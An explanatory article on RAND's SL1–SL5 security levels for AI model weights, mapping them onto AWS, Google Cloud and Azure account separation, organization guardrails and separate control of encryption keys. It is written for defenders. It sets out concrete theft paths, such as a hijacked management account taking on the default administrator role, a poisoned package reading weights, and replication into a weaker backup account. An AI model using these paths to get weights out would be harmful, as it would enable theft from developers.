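# RAND Security Levels for AI Model Weights and the Isolation That Cloud Accounts Provide

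## The five security levels and the parts of a cloud organization

The security levels SL1 to SL5 rate how well an AI developer protects its model weights against theft. Weights are the learned numbers that hold a model's capabilities, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, introduced the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5, and a system reaches a level if it can likely stop attackers of that class.

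Many developers keep their weights on machines rented from commercial cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. Cloud customers separate sensitive resources from ordinary ones mainly through accounts, encryption keys and access rules. These tools predate RAND's security levels, and RAND gives little guidance on how to arrange them. Anyone who calls a cloud set-up "SL3" is therefore making an argument, and readers need to understand both the levels and the tools to check it.

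### Why the weights are the target

Training a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day) takes a lot of computing power, data and research. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. The result of that spending is a set of numbers called weights. A rival would have to repeat the spending to rebuild the model, but a thief who copies the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture (the structure of the network before training). RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

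Concentrating on weights is also practical because they are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and training data often come from public sources. But frontier weights take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. Even so, RAND counts one certain case and one arguable one in which a leading model of its time was irreversibly leaked, and cites the leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

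The scale covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It does not cover sabotage of a model, outages, misuse through the public interface or theft of source code, so a developer at a high level may still be weak in any of these areas.

### The attackers and the levels

RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity (OC) on a scale that parallels the security levels. The descriptions give rough upper limits on the people, time and money for a single operation.

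| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough upper limit of the operation | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, $1,000; no existing infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers; better hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000; personal attack infrastructure, no existing access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority targets |
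| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, major infrastructure; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million; state resources such as intercepted communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
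| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion; state infrastructure built over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

Attacker budgets grow tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5.

The levels are also worded differently. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, while at SL5 someone "could plausibly" claim that it does. The definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 cover only *most* operations in the attacker's class. This limit matters a good deal at SL4 because RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

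SL3 covers both outside gangs and employees with a grudge. RAND grouped them because robust defense against either costs about the same. The measures only partly overlap, and SL3 includes all the measures for both. The threat models below SL3 leave out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. For a cloud customer, this means that a design whose only weakness is its own administrators can qualify for SL2 but not for SL3.

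Each level includes all the lower ones. An OC3 attacker can do whatever an OC1 or OC2 attacker can, so the SL3 list of measures begins with everything from SL1 and SL2. A developer that lets staff share passwords has not reached SL1, even if it has bought an SL4 device.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, kept these definitions word for word. It renamed SL1 to SL5 as WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from its new scale for protecting research ideas.

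### How RAND built the benchmarks

A definition such as "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates" does not specify which security measures a team should install, so RAND wrote a benchmark for each level, a list of the concrete measures it estimated to be the minimum for a system at that level.

The main source was interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31). Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six held other senior posts there; six worked on information security for national-security agencies, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers, and two specialized in insider threats. With their help and a review of published cases, RAND drew up 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories:

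- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery

RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if several experts vouched for non-public cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely.

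The experts then judged how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Every score stands for a band of probability that a single operation succeeds:

| Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 20% |
| 2 | 20–40% |
| 3 | 40–60% |
| 4 | 60–80% |
| 5 | more than 80% |

Each score assumes that the target is an average technology company with SL1 protections. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker meaningfully closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to take the risk. For a mixed class such as OC3, the score describes whichever member is best at that attack.

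Under the rule linking scores to benchmarks, a measure against an attack vector belongs in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on that vector. Bribery and similar cooperation score 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, and a program against insider threats first appears in the SL3 benchmark. Placing a trained agent among a company's job applicants scores 1 up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so defenses against planted employees are not needed until SL4.

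The rule is weak at the low end because a score of 1 covers any chance of success up to 20%, and RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the overall chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.2, five attempts give about 67%. This is a worst case, since real attempts are hardly independent and most vectors with a score of 1 presumably have a chance well below 20%, but "infeasible" would still be too strong a word for a score of 1.

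RAND also used judgment in applying the rule. The scores are a rounded "center of mass" of opinions, some given as ranges or in words, and RAND discarded a claim that an attack was infeasible when known cases contradicted it. Further rounds of consultation then shaped the lists, partly to make sure that defenses overlap. One result is that extra, less secure copies of sensitive data already score 2 for amateurs, while explicit control over copies of the weights first appears at SL2.

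The scores may be too low for the strongest attackers. Several national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. The analysis also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, so a developer whose own government might try to take the weights faces a harder problem than the levels describe.

RAND states that the benchmarks are meant to inform a security team's decisions and are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Others have since begun to write a standard for the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its terminology from RAND's report and gives a first revision of requirements for AI data centers.

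### Where the experts disagreed

The benchmarks are more trustworthy for the lower security levels than for the higher ones. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On SL3 they disagreed over details, with some wanting a slightly higher or lower benchmark and others wanting to add or remove a few items. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark would already stop every existing attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

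The feasibility scores show the same pattern, with agreement about attackers up to OC3 and much less about OC4 and OC5. Views varied little on ordinary digital attacks but widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and side channels (leaks of information through, for example, a machine's power use or radio emissions), where much of the evidence is secret.

Experts also disagreed about particular measures. Several insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorized access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They were just as divided over limits on how fast data may leave a system with access to weights. They agreed more on which measures belong in a benchmark than on which contribute most to security, so the lists don't show which missing measure matters most.

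In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found much the same when they consulted a different panel of 20 experts about protecting research ideas. These experts also agreed on the two lowest levels. Their views on costly physical defenses differed partly by professional background. Some people from conventional cybersecurity doubted that the defenses were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential against states. Expert consensus can therefore support a claim that a cloud design reaches SL2, but there is no such consensus for SL4 or SL5, so a claim to reach either level has to be justified by its own reasoning.

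### The parts of a cloud organization

An *account* is the basic container of resources and permissions on Amazon Web Services. It holds virtual machines, stored files, encryption keys and the rules about who may use them. Nobody in one account can access what is in another unless someone writes a rule allowing it. The nearest equivalent is a project in Google Cloud and a subscription in Azure. The word "account" can refer to all three, but they differ in where user identities are kept. An Amazon account can contain its own, while Google Cloud and Azure keep human users in a directory above the projects or subscriptions, so one person with one login may hold rights in dozens of them.

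A sizeable company has many cloud accounts and governs them together as a *cloud organization*, with common policies, one bill and usually one sign-in system for staff. A *management account*, or on Google Cloud and Azure an administrator role with similar powers, sits at the top of the organization. Whoever controls that account or role can create accounts and change the policies that apply to them, and can usually gain access to them too.

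The *control plane* consists of the provider's own systems for checking identities, evaluating permissions and carrying out administrative commands. When an engineer asks to read a file or start a machine, these systems allow or reject the request. The boundary between two accounts consists mainly of these permission checks. The accounts need not be physically separated, and their virtual machines may run on the same server even if neither account has any access to the other.

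The *key management service* holds encryption keys and decrypts only for callers that its policy allows. For a large file, a small data key usually encrypts the file, and the service encrypts the data key with a master key. The master key stays inside the service, so a thief who takes the encrypted file and its encrypted data key can read neither.

The cloud provider and the customer divide the work of security, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware, the control plane, and the software that separates one customer's virtual machines from another's. The customer secures everything it sets up on top of these, including its users, access rules and software.

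### One weight file, from storage to GPU memory

Suppose that a training run has just finished and has left a file of one terabyte.

The training job sends the file to the provider's storage service, which stores it in a bucket, a named container that belongs to one account. Before writing anything to disk, the storage service gets a data key from the key management service and encrypts the file with it. It stores an encrypted copy of the data key with the file.

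Some days later a server starts up to run the model for users. The provider issues short-lived credentials to the server's machine identity, and the server uses them to request the file. The control plane determines which identity sent the request and checks the request against the rules on that identity, the bucket and the whole organization.

If the request passes, the storage service sends the encrypted data key to the key management service for decryption. On Amazon's cloud, the caller normally needs its own permission to use the key, so this step is a second access check. On Google Cloud and Azure, the customer typically gives that permission to the storage service, and any caller with rights to the file then receives the decrypted file.

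The file travels to the server over an encrypted connection. Software on the server unpacks it into ordinary memory, then copies it into the memory of the GPUs, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. The weights then remain unencrypted while the model is in service, unless the machine uses confidential computing, which processes data inside hardware-protected memory that is meant to be inaccessible to the machine's operator.

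| Stage | What the customer must get right | What the provider must get right |
|---|---|---|
| File in storage | Choice of account, rules on the bucket, removal of stray copies | Guarded buildings, disks, the storage service |
| Request for the file | Few identities with narrow permissions | Correct checks of identity and rules |
| Decryption | Who or what may use the key | Secrecy of the master key, enforcement of its policy |
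| Weights in memory | The server's software, logins and outgoing connections | Separation from other customers and from its own staff |

A thief needs a weakness in only one cell of that table to steal the weights. Perfect access rules on the bucket don't protect the weights if the serving software lets an outsider run code on the machine, where the weights are readable. A separate account doesn't protect against a flaw in the control plane that enforces the separation.

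### What RAND assumes about the cloud at SL1 and SL2

At the two lowest levels, RAND treats commercial cloud as the normal place for weights. Under the SL1 benchmark, weights are stored mainly, though not necessarily only, with standard cloud providers, in data centers with guards and other measures against unauthorized entry. RAND advises organizations at this level to rely on existing security products because it considers home-made ones more likely to introduce vulnerabilities than to fix them. The remaining SL1 measures are encryption of at least 128 bits, access only for the relevant groups of employees, a log of who accessed the weights and when, and a second login factor, which may be a text message. RAND considers SL1 reliable only against the most trivial attackers.

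SL2 requires guarded data centers that admit only authorized people, and RAND adds that a developer whose weights are in a standard provider's data centers satisfies this requirement. No other item in the SL2 benchmark carries such a note. The customer has to do the rest, or at least to configure it:

- Weights stay on servers and never on laptops, under encryption of at least 256 bits, with all keys in a key management system.
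- Staff who touch the weights, or code that can reach them, work from an internal network or through a VPN and confirm their identity with a hardware security key.
- The system records every such interaction in a log that nobody can edit.
- The developer either prevents uncontrolled copies or searches for them regularly.
- An accredited outside firm tests the system before anyone calls it secure.

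Cloud providers sell a tool for nearly every item on that list, but the tools only protect customers who set them up correctly. In two of the incidents RAND cites, guards at the data center would have made no difference. A misconfigured Amazon storage bucket exposed data on 123 million American households, and Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

From SL3 upward, RAND also asks for a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data and for machines that no other organization shares. At SL4, it suspects that standard cloud service will not be enough.

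RAND does not prescribe an account layout at any level. Where its benchmarks mention accounts, they nearly always mean a person's login, as in the SL1 rule against employees sharing one. RAND does not say whether weights should have their own account, who should control the management account, or whether the keys belong in the same account as the files. Mapping the levels to accounts therefore has to go through the 38 attack vectors, by checking which vectors each boundary a customer draws blocks, which it leaves open, and which class of attacker can use the open ones.

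### How to grade a cloud design

A security level is a claim about which attackers a system can stop. A benchmark is evidence for that claim, but one unprotected path to the weights makes the claim false, however strong the other evidence is. RAND's analysis implies this because it treats different kinds of attack vectors as independent routes. Further spending against malicious code does not make up for a gap in physical security or for an employee who takes bribes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also write that no single measure completely protects research ideas, because separate vectors can each lead to compromise.

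A security level applies to a whole system, not to a single account or encryption product, and a system is only as secure as its weakest path. RAND considered weights in five settings (training, research, internal use, the public interface, and installation at another organization's site). A developer may well have copies in four of them at once, each in a different account used by different people.

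A developer can meet a security level without every benchmark item, because RAND accepts that an organization may reach the same goal by slightly different means. The developer then needs to explain what stops the attack instead. Completing the checklist is not enough if there is a route to the weights that it does not cover.

A company might keep its production weights in a separate account with four administrators, hardware security keys and a well-guarded encryption key, while a research team has copied the same weights into a general research account. There, 300 employees can read them after logging in with a password and a text message. Text messages are sufficient for SL1, but SL2 requires hardware keys and control over copies like this one, so the company is at SL1 at best. An OC2 attacker could target the research account and would have no reason to attack the production account.

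## Separate accounts for model weights

If all of a company's researchers can read the production weights, an easy first remedy is to move the weights into an account that holds nothing else. The researchers lose access by default, because on Amazon Web Services (AWS) an identity in one account can read a file in another only if the rules of both accounts allow it. How much protection this adds depends on who can change those rules and on whether the weights stay in the account.

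### How a request crosses between accounts

Suppose a server in the research account requests a weight file in the weights account. The server acts through a *role*, an identity that machines or people take on for a limited time. According to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*, AWS evaluates the request once in each account and grants it only if both evaluations return "allow".

In the research account, AWS checks whether the role's own policy permits reading that file and whether anything limits the role's permissions. In the weights account, AWS checks whether the bucket's policy lists the role, or the whole research account, as a permitted reader.

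Without such rules, AWS denies the request, because every request is denied by default unless an explicit "allow" permits it (AWS, 2025). A single explicit "deny" overrides any number of allows. The root user, the login with full access that comes with every account, has access by default, but only within its own account. A new bucket has no policy that names outsiders, so the request for the weights will fail even if a research administrator gives the server's role every permission AWS offers.

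AWS looks for an explicit deny first and then goes through the remaining checks in this order:

| Check | Account whose rules count | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource control policy (organization-wide limit on files, keys and other resources) | Weights account | Administrators of the management account |
| Service control policy (organization-wide limit on identities) | Research account | Administrators of the management account |
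| Policy on the bucket | Weights account | Administrators of the weights account |
| The role's own policy | Research account | Administrators of the research account |
| Optional ceilings on one role or one login session | Research account | Administrators of the research account |

AWS illustrates the logic with a developer, Carlos, whose own account lets his role do anything to the files in a production bucket that another account owns. The policy on that bucket lets his role only read and write files, so he can't delete them. When he mistakenly tries to save a file in a log bucket, a rule in his own account blocks the request.

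AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes permissions within a single account as the union of what the identity's policy and the resource's policy allow. Leaving organization-wide limits aside, AWS grants a request for a bucket in the same account if either the identity's policy or the bucket's policy allows it and no policy denies it. If the bucket is in a different account, both policies must allow the request and no policy may deny it.

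In a shared account, a rule that lets researchers read every bucket also lets them read the weights, even if the rule's author never considered the weights. If the weights have their own account, someone who manages that account must also grant the researchers access. But if an attacker controls the research account, only *R* matters, because the attacker can set the caller's permissions.

AWS also lets an identity in the research account take on a role in the weights account, if that role's *trust policy* permits it. The two evaluations then apply to the request to take on the role. After that, the caller holds temporary credentials for an identity inside the weights account, so reading the file is an ordinary request within one account. An auditor who reviews only the bucket policies will miss this route.

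Even if the weights account trusts only one named role in the research account, its safety depends on the whole research account. Token Security, which sells identity-security software, points out that anyone in the research account who can take on that role gets its access. An attacker with enough rights there can edit the policies to give themselves that ability. The company has a commercial interest in this point, but it follows from AWS's own rules.

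### What differs on Google Cloud and Azure

On Google Cloud, administrators can grant access on a bucket, its project, a folder of projects or the whole organization. Each level inherits grants from the levels above it, so an identity with the right grant at any of them can read files in the bucket. Access normally doesn't depend on which project the identity belongs to. Azure works in a similar way, with grants on a single resource, a group of resources, a subscription or a group of subscriptions.

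On both clouds, a new identity still has no access by default because it has no grants. But a request needs only one "allow" where AWS would need two, and that one may be granted far above the weights in the resource hierarchy. If an administrator lets all researchers read storage throughout a folder, and the weights project is in that folder, those researchers can read the weights. A customer on either cloud should therefore put the weights project in its own branch of the hierarchy and review the grants above it as carefully as those on the bucket. Google Cloud also has optional policies that limit which resources an identity can reach, which act somewhat like a caller-side check.

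Azure storage also accepts keys and access tokens that work for anyone who holds them, though the customer can turn off much of this access. A separate subscription does not protect data if a token for its storage is on a public website. Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes through an Azure token that, as RAND notes, covered more data than its creators intended.

### Guardrails over the whole organization

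A company with hundreds of accounts can't count on every administrator to write good rules. AWS lets it set limits for all *member accounts*, meaning every account in the organization except the management account. These limits only cap permissions, which ordinary policies must still grant.

Service control policies limit what an organization's identities can do. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, if one of these policies blocks an action at any level above an account, nobody in that account can perform it, including full administrators and the root user. Resource control policies limit what anyone can do to the organization's files, keys and other resources, and AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* states that they also apply to callers from outside the organization.

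AWS introduced resource control policies in November 2024, several months after RAND published its levels (AWS, 2024). Service control policies apply only to an organization's own identities, so they cannot stop an outsider who gets in through a careless bucket policy. Before resource control policies, customers had to block such outsiders in each bucket's own policy.

The following table assumes that the customer has attached both kinds of guardrail to all its accounts:

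| Request | Service control policy applies? | Resource control policy applies? |
|---|---|---|
| A member account's user or root user reads a file in a member account | Yes | Yes |
| An outsider reads a file in a member account | No | Yes |
| A member account's user writes a file to an account outside the organization | Yes | No |
| A user in the management account reads a file in a member account | No | Yes |
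| A user in the management account reads a file in the management account | No | No |
| An AWS service acts through a service-linked role, which AWS defines for that service | No | No |

Resource control policies cover 25 AWS services, including file storage and key management, but not the virtual disks of servers. An engineer who has loaded the weights onto a server could still save an image of its disk and share it with another account. For resources that the policies don't cover, AWS recommends separate resource policies and automated monitoring. A service control policy can also forbid staff to share disk images.

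An organization's guardrails no longer apply to an account that leaves it. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* includes a ready-made rule against leaving the organization, closing the account or accepting an invitation to another organization. The set-up it describes is open to a limited number of customers, and others have to write this rule themselves.

AWS's *Best practices for a multi-account environment* recommends using a central feature to remove root user credentials from member accounts. New accounts then start without root credentials, but AWS re:Post's *Centralized Root Access in AWS Organizations* warns that administrators must delete the credentials of existing accounts one by one. A weights account older than the feature may therefore still have a working root password.

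### The management account as an exception

Guardrails offer little protection against the management account, because its administrators control them. These administrators can remove an account from the organization, as AWS's *The management account, trusted access, and delegated administrators* explains. They can also turn off service control policies for the whole organization. AWS then detaches all of these policies, and turning them back on doesn't reattach them.

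The management account usually provides access to the other accounts too. According to Packt's *Best practices for managing multi-account architectures*, part of a book for cloud engineers, AWS by default places a role with administrator permissions in the organization's accounts. FireMon's *AWS Organization Account Access Role*, documentation from a security-software vendor, gives the role's name as OrganizationAccountAccessRole. Any user or role in the management account with permission to assume roles can assume this one. Customers can restrict or remove it.

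AWS's *Best practices for the management account* advises customers to limit who can access the account, and AWS recommends creating the organization from a new account. A company that uses its oldest account instead may leave years of forgotten users and access keys where no guardrail restricts them. Companies should never keep weights in the management account, since neither kind of guardrail protects files there.

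Google Cloud and Azure have no exempt account, but an organization administrator on Google Cloud can grant any role on any project, including to themselves. On Azure, a global administrator of the user directory can take control of access to every subscription by changing one setting.

### Which attacks the boundary stops

A separate account helps most when the attacker starts elsewhere in the company and has no authorized path to the weights. The table shows how this applies to RAND's nine categories of attack.

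| Category of attack | What a separate weights account changes |
|---|---|
| Compromising existing credentials | Much: a login stolen elsewhere has no rights to the weights unless someone has granted them |
| Bypassing the main security system | Much: mistakes in other accounts don't expose the weights, and stray copies are easier to find |
| Running unauthorized code | Some: malicious code in other accounts stays outside, but code on the serving machines is already inside |
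| Human intelligence | Some: fewer employees are worth bribing, but one bribed administrator is enough |
| Supply chain attacks | Little, if the compromised product runs next to the weights or belongs to the provider |
| Undermining the access control system | Little: the account boundary is part of that system |
| Attacks specific to AI | Little: someone who imitates the model through its public interface never asks for the file |
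| Unusual access to data or networks | Almost none: two accounts may share a physical server |
| Physical access | None |

The case for separate accounts is strong when credentials are stolen, because theft often begins far from the target. RAND cites a researcher who found dozens of AWS administrator keys in public software packages, where companies and universities had published them by accident. A thief with such a key can take any weights stored in the account it opens, but needs another attack if the weights are in a separate account that the first one can't reach. In the hack of the Sands casino company, the attackers used a senior engineer's credentials to move from a poorly protected test server to the rest of the network. Separate accounts would have limited such an attack only if the engineer's credentials had not worked in all of them.

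Misconfiguration is also common. RAND cites a collection of about 20,000 US data breaches, more than 11 percent of which involved organizations disclosing information by accident. Separation reduces this risk partly because a weights account needs few rules, while a research account may have thousands that its users change daily. In an account with one bucket and three roles, a person can read every policy in an afternoon, and an unexpected change is easy to notice.

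A flaw in the provider's control plane may let an attacker bypass the bucket policy, the guardrails and the account boundary all at once, either by forging the control plane's credentials or by causing it to approve a request it should deny.

### Which benchmark measures an account can carry

A separate account for weights makes SL1's access control simple, because the list of people who can enter the account is nearly the same as the list of people who could read the weights. SL1 also requires an access log, so a new account with excellent access rules could still fall short of SL1 if the customer hasn't turned on logging for file reads. AWS records administrative changes by default but not reads of individual files, and Google Cloud and Azure also leave this kind of logging off by default for ordinary storage.

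Organizations usually make the log uneditable, as SL2 requires, by sending the records to another account where the administrators of the weights account have no rights. An administrator who reads the weights without permission then can't erase the evidence.

SL2's control of copies is the measure that fits account separation best. RAND does not want the weights to end up as "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". If one account is designated for the weights, no copies should exist in any other account, so a team searching for stray copies can look for very large files in the other accounts without having to judge whether each copy belongs where it is. Splitting or compressing a file would defeat a search by size alone, but the SL2 threat model excludes insiders who would do that on purpose. RAND calls centralizing copies in a few controlled systems a prerequisite for many other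 kinds of security.

At SL3, weights must be kept in a small number of centrally managed locations, and employees must not be able to simply make another copy. RAND allows separate copies for purposes such as training, research and production. On a cloud, each of these three copies could sit in its own account, with one small team managing the accounts and guardrails against sharing and copying. This setup also suits RAND's preference at SL3 for rules that software enforces over rules that staff have to remember.

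A separate account doesn't meet all of SL3's requirements for copying. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve full copying each time, and the number of copies must be fixed in advance. AWS allows a request from a single administrator with sufficient permission, whether or not anyone else has approved it, so the customer has to build the approval process separately and make it the only way to obtain that permission. SL3 also limits how many people have access and bars even authorized users from reading the raw file. Keeping the file in a separate account doesn't by itself enforce either rule.

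### A malicious package in the research account

In December 2022, attackers replaced a component of PyTorch-nightly, the test version of a widely used machine-learning library, with a malicious package. The package stole sensitive data from the systems that installed it. If a researcher installs a package like this on a server in the research account, the attacker's code runs with the permissions of the server's role.

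If no policy in the weights account mentions the research account, the weights are safe from this attack. The code can try to read the file, and with enough rights in the research account it can rewrite its own permissions, but the weights account still denies the request. With everything in one account, the server's role might well have had permission to read every bucket.

The result changes if researchers need the weights for their experiments and the bucket policy names their role. Code on a server with that role can then read the file with no further attack, and both evaluations correctly end in "allow". If the package is installed on a different server in the same account, the attacker may still reach the named role in the way Token Security describes. If a researcher has saved a copy in the research account, reading that copy doesn't require crossing the account boundary.

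A separate account therefore stops the malicious package only if researchers can work without the file. They could send questions to a model that runs in the weights account and receive only its answers. Researchers who need to change the weights could run their jobs in an account under the same strict control, but a compromised package could still enter that account with the software the jobs use.

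### A compromised organization administrator

An attacker who has stolen the login of an administrator in the management account can take on the default administrator role in the weights account, add permission to read the bucket and download the file. This takes a few commands, plus the time needed to copy a terabyte.

A guardrail that blocks the default role from reading weights would apply to the attacker, who is now using an identity in a member account, but the attacker can detach it first. If the company has deleted the default role, the attacker can often use the shared sign-in system to assign a new role. If the same account also runs the organization's logging, the attacker can turn that off.

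A dishonest administrator can do the same without stealing anything. RAND's experts described a related weakness in systems with several layers of defense, where some people in operations, legal or compliance roles hold emergency "break glass" access that can open everything at once. RAND is particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses many of the defenses, and because some of the departments that hold it have little technical knowledge.

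The best option within the cloud is to put the weights in a separate organization with its own management account and sign-in. Administrators of the main organization then have no more power over the weights than an outsider does. The new organization's administrators are still a risk, but they are perhaps four people who do little else, instead of a general operations team. The company loses shared billing and shared guardrails, and has to maintain each organization's setup separately.

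### A replication rule into a weaker account

The most ordinary of the three failures starts without an attacker. An engineer who is worried about losing the weights sets up replication, a storage feature that automatically copies each new file to another bucket. That bucket is in a backup account, where 40 operations staff can read everything.

As with other requests between accounts, AWS allows the copying only if both accounts permit it. The replication role in the weights account needs permission to read from the source bucket and write to the destination bucket, and the destination's bucket policy must accept files from that role. AWS's example with Carlos includes permission to replicate files into the production bucket, so a customer who adapts it for a backup bucket may grant that permission without noticing.

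From then on, the backup account's access rules determine who can read the copies. The bucket policy on the original does not apply to them, and neither does a resource control policy attached only to the weights account, since AWS states that such a policy has no effect on resources in other accounts. Every later version of the model is also copied automatically until someone deletes the replication rule. RAND lists backups among its examples of less secure copies and cites Uber, which kept backups of user data in a weaker environment that attackers exploited.

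Separation fails here because the account boundary mainly controls who can get in, while replication copies data out once a trusted identity has set it up. To prevent this, a company can use a service control policy on the weights account to stop everyone except one closely held role from changing replication settings. It can also attach its resource control policies above both accounts so that they cover the backups too, although AWS cannot distinguish weights from other files and would apply the same limits to everything in the bucket. A company that does neither and never searches for copies does not meet SL2, however strict the original account is.

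### The grade for separate accounts

A separate account strongly supports a claim of SL2. Attackers at that level usually try stolen passwords, exposed keys and configuration mistakes. When these occur elsewhere in the company, the account boundary stops most of them from giving access to the weights. It also makes it practical for a small security team to control copies of the weights. The company has to meet the rest of the SL2 list separately, such as hardware security keys and an outside test.

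At SL3, weights on a commercial cloud need to be kept separate from other systems. This is an inference from the rule that employees must be unable to simply make another copy, since anyone who administers the account that holds the weights can copy them. To prevent administrators of research or backup systems from doing so, a company has to put the weights where those people have no administrative rights, which on AWS means a separate account.

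Separate accounts alone do not reach SL3, which has to withstand insiders and also requires two independent security layers. RAND defines independent layers as defenses that should each hold even if all the others have completely failed. The bucket policy, the guardrails and the account boundary are not independent, because they all depend on the same control plane. One login can defeat all three, as the case of the organization administrator shows.

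Even a stricter design would need further controls on administrators and serving software to reach SL3. In such a design, the weights would have their own organization with three administrators, no role that outsiders can take on, no person with permission to read the file, and guardrails against sharing and replication. RAND accepts slightly different means to the same goal, so the guardrails against outside callers might count toward a higher grade, although they did not exist when RAND wrote the benchmark. The design might well stop a criminal group that attacks from outside. But any of the three administrators could still change the rules alone, and the serving software must still read the whole file.

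The argument for a lower grade is that a separate account may provide little real separation. Engineers may enter the research and weights accounts through the same sign-in page, so that one stolen session opens both. Dozens of people may also be able to use the default administrator role from the management account. An OC2 attacker could then get in with one successful phishing message, which leaves the arrangement at SL1. To justify an SL2 grade, the company has to give the weights account its own short list of users, require a hardware key for every sign-in, and remove the default role or restrict it to the few people who need it.

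## Separate control of encryption keys

Anyone who administers a weights account can give themselves access to the weights in it. A company can prevent this by encrypting the weights and giving another team control of the key. The account's administrators then hold a file they can't read, but every machine that runs the model still needs the unencrypted weights.

### Envelope encryption of a weight file

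AWS uses the name envelope encryption for the arrangement described earlier, in which a master key protects the data key that encrypts a file. For a weight file *W*, a data key *d* and a master key *m*, the storage service keeps two items:

*C* = Encrypt(*d*, *W*)

*E* = Encrypt(*m*, *d*)

*C* is as large as the model, about a terabyte in the earlier example, while *d* is 32 bytes long. AWS keeps *m* in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store keys and perform encryption and decryption internally. The key *m* never leaves these devices unencrypted.

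Amazon's storage service, S3, receives two copies of each new data key, one in plaintext and one encrypted under the master key. AWS says S3 removes the plaintext copy from memory as soon as possible after encrypting the file.

With envelope encryption, putting a file under a different master key also takes little computation, since the company only has to re-encrypt the data key and not the whole terabyte.

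The choice of who may use an encryption key matters far more than the key's length, which is rarely the weak point. A computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key, and RAND accepts keys that short only at SL1. Attackers instead look for someone who is allowed to use the key.

### A training node requests the weights

Suppose that the bucket and the training machines (nodes) are in the weights account, while the master key is in a key account that a different team administers. A node that needs the weights gets them in six steps:

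1. The node, acting through its role, sends S3 a signed request for the file.
2. AWS checks whether the rules in the weights account let this role read the file.
3. S3 sends the encrypted data key to the key management service.
4. AWS checks whether the key's policy, in the key account, lets this role decrypt, and whether a policy in the weights account gives the role the same right.
5. The key service decrypts the data key and returns it to S3.
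6. S3 decrypts the file and sends it to the node over an encrypted connection.

The node receives the weights but neither key. An attacker needs both the storage approval in step 2 and the key approval in step 4. The administrators of the weights account control the storage approval and can grant it to anyone. They can't grant the key approval on their own, because the key's policy and the caller's own policy must both permit the use (AWS, *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key*, 2026).

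AWS also logs each use of the key in both accounts, so an administrator of the weights account can't erase the key team's record. Some operations, such as scheduling the key's deletion, always fail when attempted from outside the key account, even if the key's policy allows them.

The strength of the key approval depends on whom the key's policy lists. If it lists the whole weights account, administrators there can grant the permission to any user or role in the account, so one dishonest administrator can defeat both approvals. If it lists only the training role, that administrator has to act as the training role, which takes only minutes to arrange for someone who can edit the role's trust policy. The company therefore needs either a guardrail against such edits or to move the nodes and their roles to an account that the storage administrators don't control.

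A careless policy can also undo the separation. If the policy has an asterisk in place of a name and sets no further conditions, it gives every identity in every AWS account permission to use the key. Outsiders would still need access to the file, but the key would no longer add any protection.

The team that controls the keys may have to grant decrypt permission even to a job that only saves weights, because S3 accepts files of this size only in parts and AWS requires that permission for such uploads. The storage rules then have to stop the job from reading other weights in the bucket.

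Both approvals also fail to provide protection if the two accounts belong to the same cloud organization and an attacker controls its management account. For key separation to withstand this attack, a company has to keep the key in another cloud organization or outside the cloud.

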